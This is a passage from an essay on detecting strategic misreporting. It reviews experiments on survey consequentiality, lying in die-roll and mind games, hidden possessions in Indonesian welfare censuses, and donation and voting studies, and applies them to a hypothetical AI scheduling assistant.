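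According to Groothuis and colleagues, the skeptics in the Iowa survey were less likely to support the policy. In Carson, Groves and List's experiment, by contrast, people whose votes could not count were more likely to say yes. Both results are consistent with theory, which makes no prediction about people with no influence. Some may say yes because it is pleasant and commits them to nothing, and others may say no to protest against a survey they consider pointless. Answers from people with no influence are therefore a poor measure of sincere reports unless the experimenter knows how those people treat a question that doesn't matter.

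Groothuis and colleagues found less regular results in a mail survey about water conservation in two counties of western North Carolina. They proposed a program with a one-time tax of $5 to $150 and got 591 usable responses. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they believed county policymakers would consider the votes. From the lowest rating to the highest, the shares voting for the program were 17%, 43%, 46%, 73% and 46%. The jump after the lowest rating fits the knife-edge pattern, but the rise to 73% and the drop back to 46% do not.

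The responses to the tax give another reason to doubt a break just above zero. People who chose 3 or higher were less likely to vote for the program when the tax was higher, as expected if they were weighing its cost. Among people who chose 1 or 2, the size of the tax made no significant difference. So people who chose 2, who thought the survey had a little influence, seem to have ignored the tax just as those who chose 1 did.

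People who were randomly assigned a higher tax were also less likely to think that policymakers would consider the results. Groothuis and colleagues' explanation is that a more expensive program will attract fewer votes, so it is less likely to pass and the survey is less likely to change policy. People may also just dismiss a proposal they dislike. Under either explanation, sorting respondents by how much influence they think they have partly sorts them by how much they like the proposal.

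In *Measuring consequentiality*, Mohr, Groothuis and colleagues (2021) asked more detailed questions in a survey of 737 people about a stormwater plan for the Appalachian region. They asked separately whether people believed the survey would affect policy and whether they believed taxes would rise to pay for the plan. They also tried stricter and looser rules for deciding who counted as a believer. Under every rule, willingness to pay was positive among believers and could not be told apart from zero among the rest, which they take as support for the knife-edge.

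People who thought the survey would influence policy were more likely to favor the plan, but expecting to pay for it made no difference. This is odd if respondents were weighing costs and benefits, because people who expected to get the plan for free had more reason to vote for it. Perhaps people who like a plan also like to think that the county will listen to them. People with more confidence in the local government also believed more strongly that the survey would have influence, which suggests that their answers about its influence partly measured trust.

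Brent, Gangadharan and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in preference elicitation for environmental public goods*, randomly assigned whether people's choices would have real consequences, instead of asking whether people believed they would. Interviewers visited 981 homeowners in Melbourne and Sydney and asked each to make ten choices among local water projects. Some homeowners first received up to A$53.10 in cash, and some of these earned part of it in a short game. Everyone who received cash learned that one of their choices, drawn at random, would determine how much of it went to a local water project. The others made the same choices with no money involved.

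Real payment had no significant effect on how strongly the whole sample responded to cost, but it made people with low incomes 84% more sensitive to it. The researchers estimate that, without real payment, low-income respondents overstated what they would pay for improvements by a factor of at least 1.72. They attribute this to doubts about whether anyone would collect the payment. But A$50 is also worth more to someone with little money, so the treatment raised the stakes most for this group. The experiment doesn't show whether these people had been exaggerating to get a project they didn't expect to pay for or had not thought hard about the cost until the money was in their hands.

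An experimenter testing an AI system should therefore randomly assign how much users' answers influence the system, and ask users about their perceived influence only to check that they noticed. Telling users that their answers matter may not be enough. Brent and colleagues cite two recent studies that cast doubt on whether short scripts of this kind make survey answers more truthful, and the Purdue students seem to have barely noticed theirs.

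### When people doubt that the program will work

A respondent who is unsure whether the government will adopt a program or make her pay for it may also suspect that it will take her money and not deliver the program. Sun and Vásquez argue in *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk* that this suspicion explains many of the low or zero values that survey researchers classify as protests and often throw away. Their paper is so far an undated extended abstract with the theory and a proposed design. It has no results yet, but they describe an empirical application as in progress.

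Suppose a respondent would pay $100 for a program that was sure to clean up her river, but thinks there is a 40% chance that it will fail after she has paid. If she is neutral toward risk, the program is worth $60 to her. In general, her stated value is

*V* · (1 − *q*),

where *V* is what she would pay for certain delivery and *q* is the chance of failure as she sees it. The more she distrusts the government, the less she says.

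Sun and Vásquez call this strategic shading, but it is not strategic misreporting in the sense used here. The respondent would vote against the program at $70 in a binding referendum, and given her own views she would be right to. Their theory doesn't require any incentive to lie. But she may think about failure only when her answer counts. She may say $100 when nothing depends on her answer, because she takes the program as described, and $60 when the government might act on it, because she remembers the last project that went wrong. Her report then changes with leverage even though she isn't trying to influence anyone, which violates the leverage test's second premise.

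They propose to measure these doubts by pairing a survey with an experiment. Participants in the experiment know the real chance of failure, so researchers can work out what they would pay if delivery were certain. If that amount averages $60 and the survey average is $45, people on average give the program a 75% chance of working. This holds only if people who value the program more are neither more nor less trusting than others. With further assumptions, the method can also estimate how trust varies across the population.

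The scheduling assistant's users may have similar doubts. Someone who wants five protected hours but expects colleagues to book over two of them might ask for only three, since the other two would clutter her calendar. An experimenter could test this by guaranteeing to some users that nobody can override their sessions. If their requests rose to five hours while leverage stayed the same, distrust would explain the requests for three better than an attempt to steer the assistant would.

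## False reports of fact in laboratories and welfare records

When a user asks an AI assistant for three hours of exercise instead of five, an experimenter can only guess how much she really wants. False reports of fact are easier to measure. If a woman rolls a two on a die and reports a five, her sincere report would have been two, so she has misreported by three points. More careful thought, the main rival explanation in surveys, can explain little of that gap, because she can read a die at a glance. Lying tasks therefore test the first premise, that misreporting grows with the incentive, almost in isolation. They can't test the second, that sincere answers don't change, because thinking again about a die roll doesn't change the number rolled.

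False reports of preferences are less clear-cut than false reports of fact. Most people know when they have lied about a die roll, but someone who asks for five hours when she would be happy with four may tell herself that she wants five, so the misreport may bother her less. She also runs little risk of being caught, since nobody can look up what she wants. In most lying tasks, a higher report always pays more, so these tasks are a better model of the employee who wants as many meeting rooms as possible than of the user who wants exactly 60 minutes.

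### Rolling a die in private

Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) designed the best-known lying task. A participant rolls a fair die in private and reports the number. She receives that many Swiss francs, except that a six earns nothing. The researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but if far fewer than a sixth of a large group report a six, some people who rolled a six must have reported another number.

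Economists have repeated the task many times. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined data from 90 studies and concluded that people lie surprisingly little. Their data, which also include private coin flips, cover 429 versions of the experiment and more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, according to the project's website.

In *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig pooled a similar number of choices from four kinds of task. They estimate that about 30% of people lied about coin flips and at most 52% about die rolls. The die-roll figure is an upper limit because it comes from people who rolled the worst number and so had the most to gain by lying. Many of those who lied about die rolls did not claim the best number. With a six-sided die that paid a dollar a point, the average payment would be $3.50 if everyone reported honestly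 and $6 if everyone claimed a six. The actual average was equivalent to $4.24.

The experiments behind these averages differ widely. Data Colada, a blog that checks published behavioral science research, argues that even coin-flip studies with the same simple design differ too much to combine meaningfully. Gerlach and colleagues themselves found signs that experiments with striking results were more likely to be published. Comparisons within a single experiment, where only the reward differs between groups, are better evidence on whether incentives matter.

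*Cheating, incentives, and money manipulation* (Charness, Blanco-Jimenez and colleagues, 2019) found no significant cheating in reports of a die roll when the reports had no effect on money, but did find cheating when they determined gains or losses. This suggests that any leverage test should include a group whose reports have no consequences.

### From one dollar to fifty

Once people have some reward for lying, raising it often doesn't change how much they lie. *Incentives and cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017) reviews the earlier evidence. Tripling the payments in the original die-roll task did not significantly change the share of people who lied. In another task, people reported how many number puzzles they had solved and could inflate the total. They lied as much for 50 cents a puzzle as for $2. In another version of this task, they exaggerated a little at 10 or 50 cents and not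 at all at $2.50 or $5.

Kajackaite and Gneezy suspected that people were afraid of getting caught. Even when researchers promise privacy, a participant might wonder about a hidden camera or a doctored die, and she might worry more when the prize is large. In their *die game*, a participant rolled a die in private and won a prize if she reported a five. To remove the fear of getting caught, they designed a *mind game*, in which a participant first thought of a number from one to six, then rolled the die, and won if she said the two matched. Even a camera pointed at the die could not expose a lie, because only she knew her number.

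The researchers recruited 1,200 people in San Diego and offered each one a prize of $1, $5, $20 or $50. Each game had two versions. In one version of the die game, participants first spent 15 minutes typing in data without pay, which the researchers thought might make them feel entitled to cheat. In one version of the mind game, a false claim took the prize away from another participant. Neither change had a clear overall effect, so the table combines the versions, with about 150 people behind each figure. If everyone were honest, 17% of participants (one in six) would win. The estimated share of liars is the percentage of the other participants who would have had to lie to produce the observed number of wins.

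| Prize | Claimed to win, die game | Estimated liars | Claimed to win, mind game | Estimated liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 29% | 14% | 30% | 16% |
| $5 | 31% | 17% | 38% | 26% |
| $20 | 33% | 19% | 45% | 34% |
| $50 | 26% | 11% | 49% | 39% |

As the prize rose, lying more than doubled in the mind game but did not change significantly in the die game. Kajackaite and Gneezy tested the trend in each game separately, so their tests do not show whether the two trends differ. A rough calculation suggests that they do. Between $1 and $50, claims of winning rose by 19 percentage points in the mind game and fell by about 3 in the die game, a difference of 22 points with a standard error of about 8.

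The two games led to opposite conclusions about the first premise, even though the prizes, the laboratory and the odds of winning honestly were the same. An experimenter who had run only the die game would have concluded that incentives don't affect how much people lie.

### How fear can cancel a reward

In Kajackaite and Gneezy's model, a person lies if the prize outweighs her dislike of lying and her fear of exposure combined. They treat the dislike as a fixed amount for each person, while the fear rises faster than the prize does.

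Suppose a participant would need $6 to overcome her dislike of lying, plus an amount to overcome her fear of exposure: 63 cents for a $5 prize, $10 for a $20 prize and $62.50 for a $50 prize. In the die game she is honest at $5, because the prize doesn't cover her dislike of lying. She lies at $20, because she comes out $4 ahead, and is honest again at $50, because she is too afraid. In the mind game she has no fear of exposure, so she lies at $20 and $50. In a group of people like her, lying in the die game would rise and then fall as the prize grew. This roughly matches the raw figures, although the fall at $50 could be chance.

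Other evidence suggests that exposure matters. In some of the experiments that Gerlach and colleagues collected, researchers could secretly trace each person's true result. The share of liars in these experiments was 36 percentage points lower than in the others, after allowing for task type and the odds of earning the top reward honestly. Participants may have guessed that someone was watching, but the experiments with tracing may also have differed in other ways.

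People also seem to limit their lies to what is plausible. In 91% of the puzzle experiments, no participant honestly solved every puzzle, so a perfect score would have looked suspicious. About as many people lied about puzzles as about die rolls, but they exaggerated much less. For the same reason, a user might hold back from asking her assistant for 30 hours of exercise a week, especially if it can see her calendar.

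A telephone study fits the exposure explanation less well. Abeler and two other colleagues called a representative sample of Germans, asked them to toss coins at home and paid them according to what they reported. No one could have checked the reports, yet the researchers found very little cheating. Kajackaite and Gneezy acknowledge the conflict but don't resolve it. Their own participants were mostly students who had come to a laboratory, and Gerlach and colleagues found more dishonesty in laboratory studies than in field studies. People who get an unexpected call at home may also be less inclined to treat the question as a game with money to win.

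The mind game may also make people feel less guilty about lying, because a participant who half remembers choosing a four can decide that it was a three. Kajackaite and Gneezy accept that this could raise the overall level of lying but say that it cannot explain why lying increased with the prize. That seems too strong, since a bigger prize also gives people more reason to fool themselves. If self-deception did contribute, some of the increase came from people who believed what they reported, and no test based only on their answers would identify them as strategic.

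In April 2026, Gneezy, Phuchada and Wellsjo registered *Incentives and lying in the cheating game*, a further test of whether incentives affect lying about die rolls.

### The price of a lie

If the mind game does remove all fear of exposure, it measures how much people dislike lying. About 16% of those who didn't win honestly would lie for $1. Another 23% would lie for an amount between $1 and $50, and the remaining 61% wanted more than $50 or would not lie for money at all. The groups were small, so each estimate could be off by about nine percentage points.

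The formula *kw*/*c* describes a person who tells bigger lies as the incentive grows. The mind game allowed only one lie, so a larger incentive changed the number of people who told it. Each extra dollar added about 2.4 percentage points to the share of liars between $1 and $5, but less than 0.2 points between $20 and $50. Overall, the incentive to misreport rose fiftyfold, while the share of liars rose about two and a half times.

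If lying rises this slowly with the incentive, a leverage test would need a large sample. Suppose an experimenter offers a $50 prize and gives one group a 10% chance, and the other a 90% chance, of being paid according to what they report. If people care about the average gain ($5 in the first group and $45 in the second) and dislike lying whether or not they get paid, the mind game suggests that about 26% of the potential liars would lie in the first group and 38% in the second. The experimenter would need roughly 360 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, and would learn more by comparing a small incentive with none.

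The die-roll experiments changed stakes, though, and leverage might affect fear differently. Reporting a lucky number for a $50 prize may look equally suspicious however likely the prize is to be paid. If so, a higher chance of payment would increase the gain from lying but not the fear, and lying could rise even in the die game. That might not happen if people expected researchers to check only the reports they pay for.

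The amount of money it takes to get people to lie also varies by setting. Kajackaite and Gneezy describe an experiment in which each participant played a chief executive announcing company earnings. A false announcement always paid 1.5 Swiss francs, while an honest one paid between 0.3 and 1.5. The share of people who chose the false announcement rose from 18% to 79% as the gain from it increased to a maximum of 1.2 francs. The researchers had told participants that reporting the wrong earnings was legal, and each person made the choice at several payoffs, so the differences between payoffs were easy to notice. Permission to lie appears to have mattered far more than the size of the payment.

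Something similar may happen when a person has an AI report for her. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and others (2025) had people hand tasks such as die-roll reporting to machines. People asked for more cheating when they could do so indirectly, for example by setting a goal such as profit, than when they had to give the machine explicit rules for what to report. Saying "earn as much as you can" seems to feel less like lying than saying "if I roll a two, report a six".

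In the leverage test, *c* therefore depends partly on how a system collects reports. An assistant with a slider marked "protect my time" may get more exaggeration than one that asks for a number of hours, even if both give the answer the same weight. An experimenter who changed the interface along with the leverage could not tell which had caused the difference. In Köbis's experiments, however, the machine misreported to someone else on a person's behalf, so they don't test whether people mind lying to an AI more or less than lying through one.

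A preference report resembles the mind game more than the die game, since only the person making it knows what she prefers. If fear of exposure keeps lies about dice from growing with the prize, lies about preferences should grow with it more readily. The exception is when the system has other records of her. An employee who claims to need quiet mornings but spends them in meetings may feel almost as exposed as someone lying about a die roll that a camera might have recorded.

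### Televisions in Indonesia

Laboratory lies involve small sums and odd tasks, whereas the answers people give welfare programs about their belongings can decide whether a family receives support for years. In countries where most people have no formal income records, many governments send interviewers from door to door to ask what each household owns. They then use a *proxy-means test* to predict each household's income from its possessions, and give benefits to households with low predicted incomes. Owning a refrigerator or a motorcycle can make a family ineligible, so it has a reason to say that it doesn't own one. Governments usually publish the questions but keep the formula secret.

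For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues persuaded the Indonesian government to build an experiment into its 2015 census of 25 million poor households. In randomly chosen provinces, interviewers asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television, and in the others they asked how many rooms the house had. A second random draw decided whether they asked about active SIM cards or about a modern toilet. The researchers then looked at a separate national survey, carried out about six months after the census, in which almost 300,000 households answered all four questions.

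Households in provinces where the census had asked about televisions were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report owning one in the later survey. About 11% of households nationwide reported owning a flat screen, so this is a 15% drop. People could have lied, or they could have bought fewer televisions to stay eligible. To find out which, Banerjee and colleagues obtained monthly sales figures covering 85% to 90% of the market from a market research firm. For purchases to explain the survey result, sales in the affected provinces would have had to fall by 61%. Sales did not fall, and the data rule out a decline of more than about 4%. The researchers conclude that at least 96% of the drop came from changes in reporting.

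This is about as close as any field study comes to the leverage test. Random assignment gave some people a reason to think that a report might affect their benefits, and their reports moved away from an independent record of their behavior. The gap grew almost entirely because the reports changed, since televisions are expensive and it is easy to deny owning one. The scheduling assistant would face a harder case, since a user can pad a calendar nearly as easily as she can exaggerate a request.

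The people who hid their televisions could not affect who got benefits by doing so. The later survey played no part in choosing recipients, and the agencies that chose them could not see identifiable answers from it. The government also didn't end up using the television question in its formula. People seem to have hidden their televisions because they mistakenly thought their answers could have an effect.

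The 15% figure may also understate how common lying was among the people who had reason to lie. The census reached only about 40% of households. If the others did not react, and flat screens were as common among the poor as in the country as a whole, then nearly 40% of owners in the census must have hidden theirs. Poorer households probably owned fewer flat screens, which would make the share higher still. But officials held meetings in every village to explain the census, so neighbors may have heard about the questions too. In that case, the lying would have been spread across more households, at a lower rate.

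None of the other three questions had a detectable effect on reports. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that denying a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for understating rooms or SIM cards or denying a toilet. People lied about the item with the biggest reward, even though they didn't know the formula. A television is also easier to hide than a room, because a family can cover it before an interviewer walks through the house. SIM cards are easy to hide too, but almost everyone has them, so they may not have seemed like a sign of wealth. With only four items, the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward's size from the effects of the risk of exposure and people's guesses about what the government was looking for.

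By the following year, 2017, the effect on reported televisions had disappeared. The estimated drop was 0.4 percentage points, significantly smaller than the first estimate, and could easily be zero. Perhaps people had forgotten the census question or had stopped connecting an ordinary survey with their benefits. The final list of beneficiaries also came into use in early 2017, after which a false answer may have seemed pointless. If an AI system tells its users once that their answers matter, the effect on what they say may fade just as quickly.

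### When officials check, and when they publish the formula

Banerjee and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people gave false answers in a census used to decide who receives aid. In Mexico, Martinelli and Parker (2009) compared what applicants claimed to own with what officials found on home visits. Many applicants hid possessions, but some claimed to own things they lacked, which could only hurt their chances. A likely reason is embarrassment at telling a stranger, for example, that they had no toilet.

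Those overstatements go against the financial incentive, so *kw*/*c* can't produce them. They are easier to explain with the value a person places on making a particular report, the term *v*(*r*) from the donation experiments. If pride leads people to overstate what they have and the benefit gives them a reason to understate it, raising the benefit might first make their reports more accurate and then make them too low. A rise in leverage could therefore shrink the gap between report and fact even though it had made people more strategic.

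Camacho and Conover (2011) studied Colombia after its eligibility formula became public, which let people know exactly which answers would help them qualify. Banerjee and colleagues call this case unusual. After the formula became public, suspiciously many households had scores just on the eligible side of the cutoff. Lying helps a family mainly by moving its score across the cutoff, so families just above it have much more reason to lie than families far below it, who already qualify. Local officials could also alter scores, so the pattern doesn't show how much the households themselves lied.

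When a formula is known, researchers can also measure how hard each behavior is to manipulate. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight did this in a field experiment in Kenya, described in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. They paid people according to how an algorithm classified their phone use and measured how much each behavior changed when the algorithm rewarded it. They then built decision rules that relied less on behaviors that were easy to change, and these outperformed standard rules once people knew how the decisions worked. Participants changed their real behavior, so the obstacles were mainly effort and inconvenience, with little of the guilt involved in a lie. The designer of a scheduling assistant could use the same method to find out whether users' requests or their calendars change more when the assistant starts using them.

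### How closely lies follow rewards

Across these studies, people misreported more when they could gain from it than when they couldn't, but almost never in proportion to the gain. In the die game, misreporting did not increase over a fiftyfold range of prizes. Abeler and colleagues, in an earlier version of their analysis, found almost no increase in average reports over a 500-fold range, but that finding rests largely on the same experiment, so it adds little evidence. In the mind game, misreporting rose slowly with the prize and levelled off at higher prizes.

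Games in which one participant advises another are the main exception. The adviser can send a false message that benefits her at the other person's expense, and people send more false messages when they stand to gain more. The rules present lying as an option, as they did for the chief executives, so players break no rule by lying and have little to fear from exposure. Gerlach and colleagues found that about half of all messages were false. But players also consider how much the lie will hurt the other person and whether that person will believe them, so the increase in false messages doesn't only reflect how people weigh money against honesty.

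Where the truth is known, a rise in misreporting as leverage increases is therefore fairly good evidence of strategy. A flat result is weak evidence of sincerity, because people who start lying at higher stakes can be offset by people who would lie for a dollar but are too nervous to lie for fifty. An experimenter who can test only two levels of leverage is most likely to detect misreporting in the range just above zero, where Charness and colleagues saw cheating appear and where misreporting in the mind game rose fastest.

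## Whether sincere gaps stay fixed as a choice comes to count

What a person says she wants may change once her answer has consequences, even if she doesn't mean to mislead anyone. The leverage test's second premise is that sincere answers don't change in this way. Experiments on giving and voting suggest that some sincere gaps shrink as leverage rises. Others may grow, because people who distrust their own willpower have a reason to ask for more than they want.

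### When a good answer gets expensive

Suppose a user would say five hours of exercise a week if nothing depended on her answer. She admires people who exercise that much and enjoys siding with them by saying five. But she wants only three hours on her calendar, because more would take time from her evenings. Saying five has no downside while the assistant ignores her answer, but once it books whatever she says, she loses two hours a week that she would rather spend on something else.

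Like the user who would say 60 minutes but wanted 80, she wants something other than what she would sincerely say. If the assistant follows her report with chance *p* and otherwise books the two hours her calendar suggests, she changes her report by

*p*(*t* − *s*)/(*p* + *c*),

where *t*, what she wants, is 3 and *s*, her sincere report, is 5. If *c*, how much she minds departing from it, is 0.5, she asks for about 4.7 hours at a chance of 0.1, 4 hours at 0.5 and 3.7 when the assistant always does as she says. The gap shrinks from 3 hours to 1.7.

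Strictly speaking, she is misreporting strategically. But her answer moves closer to what she wants, and an assistant that "corrected" it back to five would serve her worse. It seems more natural to say that her sincere gap depended on her answer having no consequences. An experimenter who expected only exaggeration could also overlook her, because the drop in her report would offset a rise in another user's.

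### Envelopes and a shredder

The donation experiments by Chen and Schonger give the clearest evidence that answers of this kind fade as they become more likely to count. In their Zurich laboratory, participants aged 18 to 30 decided how much of 20 Swiss francs to give to Doctors Without Borders (one classroom session used 10 francs). Each marked an amount on a paper form and sealed it in an envelope. A wheel with 16 numbers then determined whether the researchers opened the envelope and carried out the decision or shredded it unread. The decision had a 15 in 16 chance of counting for some participants and a 3 in 16 chance for others.

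In most experiments, someone whose decision won't move any money might still give generously on paper to impress the researchers or to contribute a decent-looking answer to science. Shredding the forms removed those motives. Participants watched a demonstration of the shredder and saw its bin opened, so they had good reason to believe that nobody would learn what a shredded form said.

People whose decisions would probably count gave an average of 25% of the money, compared with 38% among people whose decisions probably wouldn't count. But most of the envelopes were shredded unopened, leaving data from only 71 of the 264 participants. The difference was significant only at the 10% level in a regression, although a comparison of medians gave a *p*-value of 0.04. The standard error implies that the results are compatible with anything from a drop of one percentage point to a rise of 28 points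 in giving when decisions probably won't count.

The online version was larger but less strict, because the researchers could see every decision. Chen and Schonger asked 902 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to split a 50-cent bonus with the Red Cross, and told them that their decision had a 1%, 5%, 33%, 67% or 100% chance of taking effect. Average gifts rose from 18% of the bonus when the decision was certain to count to 27% when it had a 1% chance. Chen and Schonger describe the increase as 33%, based on a 7.2-percentage-point rise in their fitted line over the whole range and an average gift of 23%. The trend was significant at the 5% level.

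Most of the detectable change in gifts came when the decision was unlikely to count. Gifts at a chance of 5% or less differed clearly from gifts at 33% or more (*p* = 0.01), but splitting the sample at higher chances gave no significant difference. In Chen and Schonger's simplest model of these data, people moved only by duty would give 25%, and the cost of giving makes them fall further below that as their decision becomes more likely to count.

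The sums are small, and the online trend explains less than 1% of the variation in what people gave, but the direction was the same in both experiments. Chen and Schonger point out that the trend also matters for the many experiments that pay for one randomly chosen decision, since each decision then has only a small chance of counting. Participants who trained an AI in the ultimatum games were paid for one round in 24, so they may have stood up for fairness more readily than if every round had paid.

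### Other reasons to give more when it matters less

A donor who cares about what the charity receives on average could also produce this pattern. Suppose she wants it to get 6 of the 20 francs on average, and it gets nothing if her form is shredded. She should then give 6.40 francs when her form has a 15 in 16 chance of counting. When the chance is 3 in 16, she should give all 20, because even that would average less than 6 francs.

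Chen and Schonger tested this by changing what happened when a decision didn't count. For some participants, the charity then received the full 20 francs. The same donor would now give about 5 francs at the high chance and nothing at the low one, because the charity could already expect more than 16 francs without her. As her decision becomes less likely to count, her giving should therefore rise if the charity would otherwise get nothing and fall if it would otherwise get everything. Actual giving rose in both versions, from 28% to 40% in the first and from 20% to 34% in the second. In the online experiment, which had four such versions, giving rose by a similar amount in each, though none of the increases was significant on its own.

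People might also save themselves the effort of thinking about a decision that probably won't count, and fall back on a rule such as "share equally". They would then decide faster when the decision was unlikely to count. In the laboratory, participants took about the same time at the lower and higher chances of counting, and those who took longer didn't give less. Online, the researchers knew only how long the whole session lasted, including the time spent typing out three paragraphs of text, and sessions were shortest when the decision was certain to count. Both results go against the explanation, but time is a crude measure of thought, because someone can take a minute to settle on a rule of thumb.

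The effect may reverse when other people are watching. Chen and Schonger contrast their results with an experiment by Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in which people divided money with recipients in the same room and became more generous as their decisions became more likely to take effect. The recipients knew the odds but not whether a person or chance had produced their share, so when chance often determined the share, a stingy person could give little and have it attributed to chance. If a scheduling assistant shows colleagues how much exercise a user has asked for, she too may keep saying five as the assistant relies more on her answer, because her colleagues would know that a lower number came from her.

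Chen and Schonger also see parallels outside the laboratory. Bergstrom, Garratt and Sheehan-Connor (2009) found that people were less likely to join a bone marrow registry if it was more likely to ask members of their ethnic group to donate. A review of research on prenatal testing found that prospective parents were more likely to choose abortion after a Down syndrome diagnosis than when the diagnosis was hypothetical. But nobody randomly assigned these chances, and people in both situations could change their minds later. The ethnic groups may also differ in other ways, such as how much they trust hospitals.

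### Votes that rarely decide anything

A single vote almost never decides a large election, so people can vote for a good cause without expecting to give up much for it. Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, cite an estimate that one vote had, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 American presidential election. The economist Gordon Tullock wrote in 1971 that someone who would never give $100 to charity might vote to tax everyone $100 for the same charity. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky's *low-cost theory* of expressive voting, developed in 1993, holds that people weigh the satisfaction of supporting a cause against the expected cost of their vote.

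*Moral Bias in Large Elections* (Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni, 2009) reports some of the strongest support for the theory. Its 104 participants included voters who could back an option that paid them more, back one that was fairer and better for the group as a whole, or abstain. Voting for either option cost money. The researchers drew one voter at random and applied that voter's choice to everyone. Voters knew the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome, which ranged from 9% to 100%. As that chance rose, votes for the selfish option increased and votes for the fair one decreased.

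The selfish votes rose faster than the fair ones fell, so some of the new selfish votes must have come from people who would otherwise have abstained. The same thing could happen with an AI system that asks for feedback. Suppose 40 users would always say five hours, and 60 would say three but often ignore the question unless the answer counts. If only 20 of the 60 reply when leverage is low, the average reply is 4.3 hours. If everyone replies when leverage is high, it is 3.8. The average drops by about half an hour although nobody has changed their answer. An experimenter can avoid mistaking this drop for a change in people's answers by requiring everyone to answer, or by counting those who don't.

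Shayo and Harel (2012) found a weaker effect among 360 people who voted in groups of six on how to divide $50. Four members of each group could receive money, and two were observers with nothing to gain. Among paid members, 29% voted for an equal split when their vote had a 24% chance of deciding the outcome, and 40% did when the chance was 0.01%. The difference was significant only at the 10% level. Shayo and Harel also offered a third option, which hurt other members without helping the voter, to check whether people voted carelessly when their votes hardly mattered.

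Between 75% and 100% of the observers voted for the equal split, and their votes showed no trend as the chance changed. This suggests that people's view of fairness did not depend on that chance. The paid members probably held much the same view, but followed it less often when doing so was more likely to cost them money.

Other experiments found no effect. In one that Tyran and Wagner describe, 459 people in groups of nine received $5, $10 or $15 each and chose between keeping their own money and splitting the group's total equally. Some groups decided by majority. In others, one person's choice applied to everyone, and the rest answered knowing that their choices had no effect. About half of all choices favored sharing, and the likelihood that a choice would decide the outcome made no detectable difference. Participants' political views predicted their choices to some extent, but no better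 when those choices were less likely to count.

Tyran (2002), in *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict*, found that expressive voting was common but that its low expected cost did not explain it. He gave 220 people in classrooms about $10 each and had them vote on whether everyone should donate the money to charity. He varied the share of yes votes needed to pass the proposal, and asked people how many others they expected to vote yes. If the proposal needs half the votes, someone who expects 10% or 90% support is unlikely to decide the result, so a yes vote carries little risk of costing them the money. Someone who expects 50% support is more likely to decide it. The low-cost theory therefore predicts fewer yes votes among people who expect a close result. Instead, people were more likely to vote yes the more support they expected.

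Tyran's explanation is that people like to be on the winning side, so expected support changes the benefit of an expressive vote. An experimenter could create this effect by accident, for example if the message telling users that the assistant will now rely on their requests also mentions that most people ask for five hours. That message would change both what an answer does and how pleasant it is to give. Bischoff and Egbert (2013) ran a similar vote with 418 people and gave them information about earlier results. They found that people followed the crowd, but also voted for donations more often when they thought their own vote was less likely to decide the outcome.

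Tyran and Wagner count two studies that clearly support the low-cost theory, three that support it weakly and four that don't support it. They think the methods explain much of the disagreement. Adding voters reduces each vote's influence, but it also increases the amount a successful proposal raises and the number of people the majority can overrule. Applying one randomly drawn vote controls the odds exactly, but it makes that voter solely responsible for the result. Responsibility can work against the effect the theory predicts, as in the AI-training study where people chose more selfishly as their share of the training data shrank.

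The shredding experiment avoids both problems because each person makes the same decision alone and only the odds differ. The direction of its result therefore deserves more weight than a count of voting studies would suggest. The effects in this experiment and in Shayo and Harel's were modest, about 7 to 13 percentage points over wide ranges of probability. A leverage test could easily miss a fall of this size, or show no change because rising exaggeration offset the fall in sincere gaps.

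### Asking for seven hours to get five

Another user does want to exercise for five hours a week, but knows she won't manage it without help. For every hour the assistant books beyond her usual two, she exercises for 36 minutes and cancels the rest. If she asks for five hours, she will do 3.8, so she would have to ask for seven to do five.

If she minds overstating as much as the first user minded understating, she will stop short of seven. Let *φ* be the share of each extra booked hour that she keeps, which is 0.6 here, and let *b* again be the two hours she does by habit. Suppose her loss grows with the square of the difference between the exercise she does and the five hours she wants, and with the square of her misreport. Her best misreport is then

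*pφ*(1 − *φ*)(*s* − *b*) / (*c* + *pφ*²).

With *c* = 0.5, she adds about 0.1 hours when her report has a 10% chance of counting, 0.5 hours at 50% and 0.8 hours when it is certain to count. The gap widens with leverage, as it does for the employee who wants as many meeting rooms as possible. But she aims to do exactly the amount of exercise she would sincerely say she wants.

Seven is a truthful answer if the assistant asked how many hours to book, but a false one if it asked how much exercise she wants. In the second case, she says seven to make the assistant push her harder. That is strategic misreporting by the definition used here, though she is trying to change her own behavior on Thursday evening. It would be a mistake to treat her answer like the employee's exaggeration, because an assistant that removed the extra two hours would leave her with 3.8 hours of exercise.

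Changing how hard it is to cancel could help identify her. If she keeps every session the assistant books, *φ* is 1 and the formula gives a misreport of zero, so she asks for five. The employee has no such problem with cancellations and would go on exaggerating. A designer could randomly offer some users sessions that they can't cancel on the day, without changing how much influence their reports have. Some people would ask for less because they dislike being locked in, so the designer would also need to ask them how much exercise they intend to do.

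### Who wants to be bound

Some people choose to restrict themselves. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered customers of a bank in the Philippines a savings account that blocked withdrawals until a date or balance the customer chose. The account paid no extra interest, so its only advantage was protection from the customer's own later decisions, and 28% accepted it.

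Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, give reasons to doubt that such choices reveal much about self-control. They offered 1,248 gym members a choice between a sum of money with no conditions and a contract that paid the same sum only if they went to the gym often enough. Many chose the contract, and the contracts increased exercise. But about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often, which makes little sense for someone trying to overcome laziness. Accepting a contract had little relation to measured self-control problems, and information that made people more aware of those problems reduced demand for the contracts.

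Some gym members may have misunderstood the offer, or accepted it because it sounded like something a motivated person would do. If so, users who make high requests to a binding assistant would do so partly from confusion and partly from the same expressive motive that makes other users say five. A rising gap would then be poor evidence of either weak will or manipulation. But the gym study measured contracts with money attached, and a user may understand a calendar better than a financial offer.

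### Choosing now for next week

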